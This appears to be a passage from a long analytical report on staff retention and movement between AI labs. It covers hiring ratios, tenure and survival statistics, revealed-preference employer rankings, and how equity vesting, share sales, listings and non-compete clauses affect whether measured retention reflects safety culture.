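| 410 | 50 | 8.2 | about 6 to 11 |

The confidence interval is the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the counts, assuming that each person decided independently. It includes 3.9, the ratio expected from Zeki's figures if leavers had no favourite employer, with the smaller counts but not with the larger ones. We may therefore need numbers that SignalFire has not released to tell whether OpenAI's leavers favoured Anthropic more than the volume of hiring would predict.

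Small counts of people moving from Anthropic to OpenAI are plausible because Anthropic was recently a small company. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reported that Anthropic's headcount rose from 85 to 300 in less than a year. At 7% attrition, a company of 85 loses about six people a year, and only some of those would go to OpenAI.

The real margin of error is also wider than the table suggests, because people often move together. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him soon after, according to Nolan. The data would show three moves, but the second and third may have depended largely on the first.

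SignalFire wrote that engineers were "8 times more likely" to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, which could mean that it divided the moves by the size of each lab. Tom's Hardware, however, took the figures as numbers of people. If they are rates per employee, the minimum counts above do not apply, and R(B) / R(A) is no longer the right prediction, because it would have to account for the size of each lab.

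### Why DeepMind's ratio fell

Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. Zeki's figures confirm that this has changed, but the fall in the ratio from 12 to 2 could come from slower growth, higher attrition or both. If DeepMind had grown by 27% a year throughout, its attrition would have risen from about 2.5% to 27%. If its attrition had stayed at 9%, the rate SignalFire found at large technology companies, its growth would have fallen from 99% a year to 9%. Neither extreme is believable, even though the merger with Google Brain may have inflated the initial ratio. DeepMind probably had both slower growth and higher attrition.

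Two of Zeki's other findings look worse for DeepMind than they are. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. A share can fall because rivals hire more, and Zeki found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in the region grew at that rate, the number of people DeepMind hired there fell by about 30%, compared with a 62% fall in its share.

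DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text), although Nolan describes Zeki's findings as a net loss. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. This means that about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left.

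**Publication limits.** Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's published figures cover only the start and end of the decline, so they do not show whether it sped up after the rules changed. Any decline before the change must have had another cause.

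This explanation may be linked to safety. The *Financial Times* reported that the new approach made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products. A researcher who left for that reason would be objecting, at least in part, to how the lab handled information about risk, unlike a colleague who left because she could not publish a new training method. Each would count as one departure in Zeki's data.

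A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and that "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is consistent with researchers leaving to found their own companies. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop. Such departures lower DeepMind's ratio but don't show that researchers prefer another established lab.

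A dislike of product work is a weaker explanation for the 60% of leavers who went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, since all three build AI products. Some may have wanted to work on products at a company that was doing better. Staff told Nolan they were frustrated over Google's place in the AI race, and that frustration would push people towards whichever lab seemed to be ahead.

The cash offers that staff described came from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which would help explain why 21% of leavers went to Meta. Low morale is harder to treat as a separate cause because it can result from departures as well as lead to them. When Jumper and Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer left within a day of each other in June 2026, their colleagues had a new reason to wonder whether to stay. Nolan's article does not mention anyone who left because of how DeepMind handled safety.

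## Retention rates, tenure and the age of the company

Growth distorts retention rates much less than it distorts hiring ratios, because a retention rate follows a fixed group of hires. A lab that doubles its recruiting this year adds nobody to the group that joined in 2022. The two-year rates from SignalFire are therefore the best published evidence on whether people stay at AI labs. But they cover people who joined several years ago, when the four companies had little in common.

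### Who the two-year rates cover

Anthropic's group joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the group is everyone it had hired by early 2023.

SignalFire gives no starting date for the other groups, so it is less clear who is in them. If it used the same hiring dates for all four companies, it compared people who joined in the same job market. If it used everyone hired at least two years earlier, DeepMind's rate could include people hired as far back as 2010, when its staff had few rival labs to leave for. The method note gives 2023–2024 as the period of the analysis, which fits the first possibility better but does not confirm it.

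The headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI below come from Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*.

| Company | Founded | Staff in early 2023 | Stage | Two-year retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | about 85 | Start-up that had not yet released a product | 80% |
| DeepMind | 2010 | more than 1,000 | Research lab owned by Alphabet, about to merge with Google Brain | 78% |
| OpenAI | 2015 | about 375 | Start-up that had just released ChatGPT | 67% |
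| Meta | 2004 | about 86,000 | Listed company in the middle of large layoffs | 64% |

Meta's retention rate is the hardest to interpret because of its layoffs. The company cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced 10,000 more cuts in March 2023, together about 24% of its staff. Meta's rate is 36 percentage points short of 100%, and layoffs could account for as many as 24 of those points if recent hires lost their jobs at the same rate as everyone else.

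The 64% is also a poor guide to retention among Meta's AI researchers. Jackson notes that only 3 of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's family of AI models, still worked at the company in August 2025, or 21% after about two and a half years. That figure is surely too low for Meta's AI staff in general, because researchers known for a famous paper get more offers than most people, and two of the 14 had left to co-found the French AI company Mistral. But it does suggest that a company-wide rate can hide heavy losses in one group.

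Retention rates cover all employees, so they also depend on the mix of jobs. In 2026 SignalFire put annual attrition at large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales staff and designers. At those rates, 83% of engineers would remain after two years, but only 76% of sales staff. If a company that employed only engineers changed to equal numbers of engineers and sales staff, its two-year retention would fall by about 3.5 points, even if nobody became less willing to stay. That drop is larger than the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind. DeepMind can leave much of its selling to the rest of Google, while Anthropic has had to build its own sales force.

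### Margins of error

SignalFire did not say how many people were in each group. For a retention rate p among n hires, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 200 hires, a retention rate of 80% has a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. This margin reflects chance events in people's lives rather than ordinary sampling error, since SignalFire tried to count everyone. An engineer may leave because her husband finds work in another city, and in a small group a few such departures can noticeably change the rate.

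Anthropic's group probably numbered between 100 and 200 people. It includes the 85 staff at the start of 2023, all of whom had joined since 2021, plus those who had already left and those who joined in the first months of 2023. For a group of 100, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the underlying retention rate could be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind in retention, 80% to 78%, is far too small to distinguish from chance. Each company would need about 3,200 hires for a gap of that size to be distinguishable, nearly 40 times as many people as Anthropic employed at the start of 2023. Outdated profiles could also have created the gap. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their public profiles.

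The retention gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable. If Anthropic's group had 100 people and OpenAI's had 250 (a guess based on its headcount), the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true difference is probably between 3 and 23 points. Zeki's hiring ratios also imply much lower attrition at Anthropic.

### Why average tenure misleads

Some comparisons use the average tenure of current staff, which is easy to calculate from career profiles, instead of a retention rate. In a growing company, average tenure depends heavily on how recently the company hired, so a longer average does not necessarily indicate a better employer.

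Suppose a lab's headcount and hiring both grow at a steady rate g, and its staff leave at a steady rate s. The number of people it hired t years ago was smaller than the number it hires now by a factor of e^(−gt). Of those people, a share e^(−st) are still there. The number of current staff with tenure t is therefore proportional to e^(−(g+s)t), and the average of that distribution is

Mean tenure = 1 / (g + s)

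Both rates compound continuously instead of once a year. A lab that grows by 152% a year multiplies its staff by 2.52, so g is the natural logarithm of 2.52, or 0.92. The table applies the formula to two imaginary labs whose growth rates match Zeki's figures for Anthropic and DeepMind.

| Lab | Growth per year | g | s | Mean tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 152% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.0 years |
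| Slow-growing | 27% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 2.0 years |

The slow-growing lab loses staff more than three times as fast as the other lab, yet its staff have been there twice as long on average. Ranking the two labs by average tenure would put them in the wrong order for retention.

Anthropic's recent growth makes its tenure figures almost useless for judging whether people want to stay. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. That is growth of about 169% a year. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives a similar figure of 146% in 2026, estimated from career profiles.

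At 169% growth, the formula gives a median tenure of 8.4 months if nobody leaves. If 20% of staff leave each year, the median is 7 months, about six weeks shorter.

Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* reports a median tenure of 10 months among 1,680 engineers whose LinkedIn profiles listed Anthropic as their current employer, with 53% hired in the past year. That median is longer than the formula allows even if no one had left. Engineering may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company, or the newest hires may not have updated their profiles. Either error is larger than the effect of attrition an analyst would be looking for.

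The same problem affects wider rankings. In August 2025 SignalFire compared open-source activity with retention at more than 20 technology companies. It measured retention as the share of engineers with above-average tenure. A company that had tripled its engineering staff in two years would score poorly on that measure even if nobody had left.

Short tenure may still matter for culture. Paul Kedrosky, the investor who put Anthropic's median tenure at nine months, argued that so many recent hires could strain a company that presents itself as mission-driven, according to EconoTimes. This is plausible if Schein is right that a culture's core is assumptions that members rarely state, since newcomers need time around experienced colleagues to absorb them. But rapid hiring would cause this strain even if every employee were happy with the lab.

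### People who have not left yet

Estimates of how long people stay at a lab must account for those who are still there. If an engineer joined 10 months ago and hasn't left, her record is right-censored, meaning that her final tenure will be at least 10 months but its exact length is unknown.

Leaving out people who still work at the company makes tenure look too short, because only those who left quickly have a completed record. But many current employees have hardly had a chance to leave, so counting them all as retained makes retention look too high. The two-year retention rate avoids both mistakes by including only people hired at least two years ago, but it discards all data on more recent hires.

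The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, also includes the recent hires. It splits time in the job into short intervals and calculates what share of the people who reached each interval stayed to the end of it. Multiplying the shares up to and including a given interval gives the estimated chance of staying to the end of that interval.

A hypothetical lab hires 100 people on 1 January 2023, 200 on 1 January 2024 and 300 on 1 January 2025. A researcher who examines the records at the end of 2025 can follow the first group for three years, the second for two and the third for only one.

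| Year in the job | Staff who began the year and can be followed to its end | Left during the year | Share who stayed | Estimated chance of staying this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 270 | 54 | 80% | 90% × 80% = 72% |
| Third | 72 | 9 | 87.5% | 72% × 87.5% = 63% |

Of the 600 people hired, 477 still work at the lab, or almost 80%. Only 72% of hires stay for two years, so treating the 80% as a retention rate would wrongly make the lab's retention look as good as Anthropic's. The average tenure of the 123 people who left makes retention look worse than it is. It is about 13 months, assuming people leave on average halfway through a year, but most hires stay for more than three years.

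The method assumes that recent hires will leave at the same rates as earlier hires. In the example, the only data on the third year come from the 72 people who joined in 2023 and were still there two years later. If the 300 people hired in 2025 are more likely to leave, the curve will be too high, and the error won't be detectable in the data until they have been there longer.

### How the risk of leaving changes with time

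The formula for mean tenure assumes that a new hire is as likely to leave as someone with ten years' service, which labour economists have known for decades is wrong. In *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979), Boyan Jovanovic proposed that workers and employers learn how well they suit each other only as the work goes on. Bad matches end once this becomes clear, and the matches that survive are mostly good, so the risk of separation eventually falls.

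In *The Analysis of Interfirm Worker Mobility* (1994), Henry Farber tested this pattern using records of more than 14,000 full-time jobs held by young Americans. The monthly chance that a job would end rose to a peak at about three months and then declined. Farber also found that people who had changed jobs often were more likely to leave the next one. Part of the decline therefore occurs because frequent job changers leave early, and the workers who remain were always more likely to stay.

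The timing is probably different at AI labs, where hires are older and better paid than Farber's workers and have reason to wait for their shares to vest. The general pattern still matters when comparing companies of different ages. Suppose that at every lab 15% of staff leave in their first year, 10% in their second and 5% in each later year. A young lab with 60% of its staff in their first year, 25% in their second and 15% beyond it has attrition of about 12%. An older lab with 15%, 15% and 70% in the same groups has attrition of about 7%. The older lab looks much better, even though people with the same length of service are equally likely to leave either lab.

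Anthropic's 80% retention rate is not comparable with the 9% annual attrition that SignalFire found among engineers at large technology companies. The 80% covers only people in their first two years, while the 9% covers engineers with any length of service, many of whom long ago passed the period when people are most likely to leave. A loss of 9% a year would leave 83% after two years, so comparing the figures directly would make Anthropic appear to be behind Apple and Microsoft.

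Many of Anthropic's employees joined recently and have had little time to leave. But departures are usually most common early in a job, which should raise the company's yearly attrition. If the 7% attrition implied by Zeki's ratio is roughly right, it is impressive for a company with so many new employees.

### Founding-era hires

People who join a company in its first two years accept more uncertainty than those who join when it has thousands of staff. They often know the founders and usually get a larger share of the company. They also join before the company is prestigious, so more of them are likely to have come for its stated purpose.

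At Anthropic, that purpose was safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and they are the people counted in the 80% retention rate.

This gives the figure some value as evidence about safety. People who cared a great deal about the risks of AI, and who could see how their small company made decisions, mostly stayed for two years. If half of them had left, that would have been a bad sign. But people who have helped build something alongside friends who share their beliefs have other reasons to stay, and founders have the most. If the group numbered 100 and included all seven founders, who all stayed, then 73 of the other 93 stayed, or 78%, the same rate as at DeepMind.

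The early group's retention is also weak evidence about the company today. The 80% is based on about 100 to 200 people, and Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are too few to represent thousands, but a retention rate for people hired by early 2023 is not evidence against their account.

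People who joined DeepMind between 2021 and early 2023 joined a research lab, and most then went through its merger with Google Brain and its turn towards products. If the same dates apply to DeepMind's figure, keeping 78% of those employees through that change is arguably a stronger result than Anthropic's 80%. But two years may have been too short for the discontent to show, since the hiring ratio kept falling until 2026.

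### A fairer comparison

A better test would compare people who joined different labs at about the same time and follow them for the same period. For example, engineers who joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the first half of 2024 could all be followed for two years by the middle of 2026. Both groups would have been in their first or second year when Meta began its expensive recruiting drive in the summer of 2025. If Anthropic's 2021 hires were compared with OpenAI's 2024 hires, the Anthropic group would have been at a more settled stage when the drive began.

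Comparing employees with the same tenure over the same period would still leave the companies' ages unequal, because in early 2024 Anthropic was about three years old and OpenAI eight. Matching on company age instead would mean comparing Anthropic's hires of 2021 and 2022 with OpenAI's of 2016 and 2017, who had far fewer rival labs to choose from. No comparison can match tenure, date and company age together, but a researcher could check whether retention at each lab falls as the lab gets older. If Anthropic's rate fell towards OpenAI's as it reached the same size and age, its youth would become a more likely explanation for its early lead than its approach to risk.

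No data firm appears to have published newer two-year retention rates for these labs as of December 2026. SignalFire gave none in its June 2026 report, though it concluded that the labs' staffing is becoming more like that of large technology companies. In August 2025, three months after publishing the 80% figure, SignalFire left the newer AI labs out of its analysis of three- and four-year retention because they did not yet have enough history.

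That history is now accumulating. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, so a two-year retention rate for that year's hires would cover at least 215 people. It added at least 640 more in 2024, nearly all of whom will have reached their second anniversary by the end of 2026. A rate of 80% among 640 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with up to 8 for the published figure. Analysts could also follow the original group to its fourth year and compare its retention with SignalFire's estimate that 52% of engineers at technology companies generally stay that long.

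Two-year retention rates cannot yet cover Anthropic's largest wave of hiring. At least 82% of the people it employed in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so none of them could reach two years at the company before 2027.

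## Pay, shares and legal limits on moving

Pay, shares and contracts affect a lab's retention rate, whatever staff think of its approach to risk. In 2025 and 2026, staff at AI labs had unusually strong financial reasons to stay or leave. Many held shares worth millions of dollars that they would lose by leaving, and some had offers from rivals worth more than most people earn in a lifetime. Some at DeepMind had signed contracts that kept them from working for a competitor for months after leaving.

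### Compensating differentials

A dangerous or unpleasant job usually has to pay more than a pleasant one that needs the same skills. Economists call the difference a compensating differential. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, and Sherwin Rosen set out the standard modern version in 1986. In Rosen's model, competition adjusts pay until workers at the margin are equally happy with either job, so the difference in pay equals the value those workers place on the difference in conditions.

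Suppose a researcher turns down $900,000 a year at one lab and accepts $700,000 at another. Everything else about the second job must be worth at least $200,000 a year more to her, but that total includes her commute and the chance that the lab's shares will rise, as well as the lab's approach to risk.

Researchers traditionally estimate how much pay a working condition is worth to workers by comparing pay across many jobs that differ in that condition. This requires a measure of the condition, which outsiders don't have for safety culture. The comparison also tends to mislead when some employers are better overall, because the best jobs may offer both higher pay and better conditions.

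### How Sorkin ranks employers from job moves

Isaac Sorkin, an economist at Stanford, avoided both problems by starting from workers' choices. His *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (2018) ranks employers by how workers move between them, then checks how far pay explains the ranking. It uses US government earnings records from 27 states between late 2000 and early 2008. The records link each worker to an employer and cover about half a million employers.

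Sorkin measures an employer's pay by comparing what the same people earn at different firms. This separates firms that pay well from firms that happen to employ people who would earn a lot anywhere. The ranking comes from direct moves between employers. If workers choose between firms k and j, the model assumes that the odds of choosing k equal the value of k divided by the value of j. Adding up all of a firm's moves gives one equation per firm:

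Value of k = (hires from each other firm × that firm's value, added together) / (number of people who left k)

A firm therefore ranks highly if it hires from other highly ranked firms and loses few people. Each firm's value depends on the others', but a computer can solve all the equations at once. Google's original method for ranking web pages was similar, in that a page ranked highly if other highly ranked pages linked to it.

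The table applies the formula to three imaginary labs of equal size that make the same number of job offers.

| Lab | Hires from the other two | Leavers to the other two | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 from B, 40 from C | 20 | (20 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 20 = 4 |
| B | 10 from A, 20 from C | 30 | (10 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 30 = 2 |
| C | 10 from A, 10 from B | 60 | (10 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 60 = 1 |

Suppose workers prefer lab A to lab B and lab B to lab C, while B pays the most, A less and C the least. A must then offer better conditions than B, because workers prefer it despite the lower pay. Pay alone can explain why they prefer B to C.

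Real firms differ in size and in how many offers they make, and some workers who leave don't choose to. Sorkin observes size directly and estimates offers from the people each firm hires out of non-employment. He identifies probable layoffs by looking for workers who left a shrinking firm when an unusually high share of their colleagues did.

The estimates suggest that compensating differentials account for over half of the variation in pay between firms. Sorkin's 2017 working paper also reports that 37% of direct moves between employers came with a fall in earnings, and that later raises did not make up for moving to a lower-paying firm. Of the moves to lower-paying firms, he attributes only 40% to better conditions and the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances.

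The method assumes that workers broadly agree on which employers are better, apart from random personal differences. It leaves out the cost of moving, counteroffers and employers' screening of applicants. Sorkin had no data on hours or working conditions, so the method can estimate the total value of conditions but can't identify which ones matter.

### Applying the method to AI labs

An analyst would first need the number of moves between every pair of labs. SignalFire has published a few ratios, all involving Anthropic, but no counts. The analyst would also need to estimate how many job offers each lab makes. AI labs probably hire few people out of unemployment, so the estimate might use hires of new PhD graduates instead, but this would underestimate offers from labs that prefer experienced staff.

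Pay is the harder problem because the earnings records that Sorkin used include stock options only once they count as wages. An engineer with $5 million in start-up shares that she cannot yet sell might appear to earn $400,000. If she turned down $1 million a year from a listed company, the method would attribute her choice to excellent working conditions at her lab, when she may have expected the shares to be worth more. Any study of AI labs would have to value each person's shares at the time of the choice, including the part they would lose by leaving.

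Even with perfect pay data, safety culture would be only one part of what pay left unexplained. An analyst with data on hundreds of employers could test whether that remainder correlates with an independent measure of safety, but with only four or five labs, almost any difference between them could fit the pattern. The assumption of shared preferences also fits poorly here, because safety staff may rank the labs differently from everyone else. Ranking the labs separately for safety staff would help, but would leave very few moves to count.

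### How shares keep people in their jobs

Start-ups pay much of their compensation in shares or options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees usually earn these gradually over about four years, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves after one year of a four-year grant typically keeps a quarter and loses the rest. Many employers also set a "cliff", a minimum period (often a year) before any shares vest.

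Employees who own vested shares may not be able to sell them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that there was no public market for the shares the company was about to list. Before a listing, staff can usually sell only when the company arranges it, often through a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy shares at a set price. Employees normally keep their vested shares after they leave, although OpenAI's old exit agreements put those shares at risk. But a departing employee may have to pay to exercise her options, or may miss the next tender offer if it is open only to current staff.

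Suppose an engineer has $4.5 million in unvested shares and a rival lab offers her $3 million more than her present pay over the same period. She thinks the rival handles risk better, but moving would leave her $1.5 million worse off, so she will stay unless the better culture is worth more than that to her. If she values it at $1 million, she will stay and look the same in the retention data as a colleague who thinks their lab is the safest.

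With only $1 million in unvested shares, the same engineer would gain $2 million by moving. She would accept the offer even if she preferred her current lab's culture, as long as she valued the difference at less than $2 million. Two labs with identical safety cultures could therefore have very different retention rates because one lab's shares had risen faster. A rival can cancel this effect by replacing the shares she would lose, but this becomes expensive when a start-up's value has tripled since it granted them.

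### What happens when shares vest early

The effect of unvested shares on retention is hard to measure because a firm may give more of them to people it expects to leave. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) addresses this problem by using a change caused by an American accounting rule, FAS 123-R, which required companies to count stock options as an expense. To avoid charges on options they had already granted, 723 firms let their executives' options vest immediately. On average, this brought vesting forward by 19 months and let a departing chief executive keep another $0.8 million of options, about a year's worth of equity pay.

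The deadline fell in 2005 for some firms and 2006 for others, depending on when their financial years ended, which they had fixed long before. Departures rose first among firms with the earlier deadline and a year later among the rest, so a general change in the job market is an unlikely explanation. Jochem and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options vesting early raised voluntary departures of chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. For a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

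An accounting rule quadrupled the departure rate of these chief executives without making their companies worse to work for. The size of the effect may differ for engineers, because an AI researcher may have several offers at once, while chief executives of listed companies have few equivalent jobs to move to.

Ordinary employees respond to vesting too. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that option owners were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date. The increase was limited to voluntary departures and grew with the value of the employees' unexercised options. But the options delayed departures by only three to five months.

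A delay that long would have a modest effect on SignalFire's two-year retention rates. If 12% of staff leave each year, 77% remain after two years. If everyone who leaves waits four months longer, 81% remain. That difference is larger than Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind but much smaller than its 13-point lead over OpenAI. But the options in the study were probably worth far less than shares in a leading AI lab, so the delay at the labs could be longer.

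Shares can also affect whether one departure leads to others. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a firm whose prospects worsen when skilled people leave, which gives their colleagues a reason to follow. Vesting shares and bonus pools can slow these departures because those who stay receive more when others go. This effect should be weaker at DeepMind, whose staff are paid in shares of a parent company too large for a few researchers' forfeited grants to make much difference to those who stay. Resignations there could therefore spread because staff worry about the lab's prospects, even if safety plays no part.

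### Offers, share sales and listings in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, responded that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large. Even much smaller offers would lower retention at the labs Meta recruited from and raise Meta's ratio of arrivals to departures. The offers cannot explain the retention rates SignalFire published in May 2025, but they do affect Zeki's figures for 2025 and 2026.

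Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that July that many of his staff had turned down Meta. Their refusals could be evidence of commitment to the company's purpose, but an engineer who expected Anthropic's valuation to rise also had a financial reason to refuse. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September.

Rising share values probably helped Anthropic in SignalFire's comparison too. Between the spring of 2023 and March 2025, its valuation grew about fifteenfold, from roughly $4 billion, while OpenAI's grew about tenfold, from just under $30 billion to $300 billion. Both companies issued new shares, so the gain per share was smaller. But share gains cannot explain the whole ranking. DeepMind kept 78% of its hires and Meta kept 64%, even though the share price of DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, rose by only about three-quarters between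 January 2023 and March 2025, while Meta's more than quadrupled.

In 2025 OpenAI cut the wait before a new employee's shares began to vest from twelve months to six, then abolished the wait in December. New hires lost a reason to stay through an unhappy first year, so first-year attrition should rise. Two-year retention should change little, because people who would have left just after the twelve-month wait will leave sooner instead. The change may also attract more applicants, which would raise OpenAI's hiring ratio. It came too late to affect SignalFire's 67% retention figure.

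**Share sales.** OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. They sold about $7 billion more in August 2026 at $852 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Former employees could take part in the August sale, so staff had less reason to wait for it before leaving. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a similar plan at Anthropic in February 2026. By June, staff at the two companies had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

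If employees wait for a planned share sale before leaving, retention should be unusually high just before the sale and unusually low just after it. A rate measured at either time is therefore a poor guide to how well the lab usually retains staff.

**Stock market listings.** Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. According to company filings reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 these were worth about $235 billion, an average of $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones, but an outside estimate that Cameron cites suggests that up to 2,800 staff, about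 half the company, held more than $10 million each.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The expected listing gives OpenAI's staff a reason to stay, and that reason is now weakening at Anthropic. If Anthropic's retention falls towards OpenAI's in 2027, the different timing of the two listings could fully explain the fall.

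### Contracts that limit moving

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used such clauses for some staff in Britain. They lasted six months for some developers working on Gemini and up to a year for senior researchers, who were paid while they waited. British courts can enforce these clauses if they are reasonable.

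California has refused to enforce almost all non-competes since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 extended the ban to clauses signed in other states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Their staff can resign and join a rival immediately, which lowers retention at all three compared with DeepMind's London office. The ban does not help explain differences in retention among the three.

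Non-competes can raise DeepMind's measured retention in two ways. Some people stay because a year away from a fast-moving field would damage their careers. Others leave but keep DeepMind on their profiles until they can start their next job. If annual attrition were 12% and half of all leavers had a six-month wait that hid their departure, DeepMind's recorded two-year retention would be about 80% instead of the true 77%. Nobody has published how many staff have these clauses, so the effect could be much smaller.

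The same clauses should reduce moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, yet SignalFire recorded 10.6 such moves for every move in the opposite direction. Without the clauses, the imbalance would presumably have been greater.

| Circumstance | Where it applies | Likely effect on measured retention |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares that have risen sharply | Anthropic and OpenAI | Raises it |
| An expected share sale or listing | Anthropic until November 2026; OpenAI still | Raises it before, lowers it after |
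| Large offers from Meta since mid-2025 | OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Lowers it |
| No wait for the first shares | OpenAI hires since December 2025 | Lowers it in the first year, changes it little at two years |
| Non-compete clauses | Some DeepMind staff in Britain | Raises it |
| Ban on non-competes | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in California | Lowers it compared with DeepMind in London |

Shares favoured Anthropic in the early figures and non-competes favoured DeepMind, and these two labs had the highest retention. OpenAI's shares were rising almost as fast as Anthropic's, which makes OpenAI's lower retention harder to explain by pay. But nobody has published how much unvested equity each lab's staff held, so the effect of shares can't be subtracted from the retention figures.

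### Leaving after cashing out

Some people distrust employees who raise safety concerns only once they are rich. If an engineer works on a system for four years, sells her shares and then resigns over its dangers, a sceptic may doubt that the dangers troubled her much, since she put the money first. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Anthropic's Amodei has expressed a related concern that the money employees stand to gain could make it harder to retain people who are committed to the company's mission. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero.

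One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted to being unhappy at the prospect. Others may have guessed which answer Anthropic wanted, especially as some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. How staff act once they can sell their shares is better evidence than candidates' interview answers.

The sceptic is right that a late resignation shows a limit to how much someone would sacrifice, but the concern behind it may not be new. The engineer with $4.5 million in unvested shares may have valued a better safety culture at $1 million all along. She would then stay while leaving would cost her $1.5 million, and leave once her shares had vested.

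Money also matters less to people who already have a lot of it. An extra $3 million could change the life of an engineer with student debt, but would hardly change the life of one who already has $20 million. Rich employees' choices may therefore be better evidence of what they think of their employer, especially when they choose to stay. An engineer who stays before her shares vest may be satisfied or may just be waiting for them. If she stays after selling them, when she could afford to do almost anything else, she probably likes the job.

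But wealth also gives people new reasons to leave. Those who no longer need a salary may retire, start companies, give money away or spend more time with their children, and none of that reflects on how their lab treats risk. Where they go next matters because a rich researcher who takes the same job at a rival for less pay has rejected something about her old lab, while one who retires may have had no complaint.

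### Testing whether money was holding people back

If unvested or unsaleable shares were keeping people at a lab, departures should rise after a share sale. Anthropic's listing provides several dates on which this could be tested. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. More shares, some of which belong to investors, become available on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with the largest early release, of 1.7 billion shares, just after the company publishes its results for 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives these dates from the prospectus.

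The dates are too close together to study separately, since career profiles usually give only the month of a move. An analyst could treat November to March as one period and compare it with the same months a year earlier, to account for the departures that follow annual bonuses each year. Departures from DeepMind and Meta, where staff could sell their shares throughout, would show whether departures were rising across the industry. Because people update their profiles late, the results would not be reliable until well into the second half of 2027.

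Comparing new hires with longer-serving staff at Anthropic would give even stronger evidence. New hires have few vested shares to sell, so a share sale should hardly affect whether they leave. If departures after a sale rose only among longer-serving staff, money would be a likely cause. A rise among new hires as well would probably mean that something else had changed at the company.

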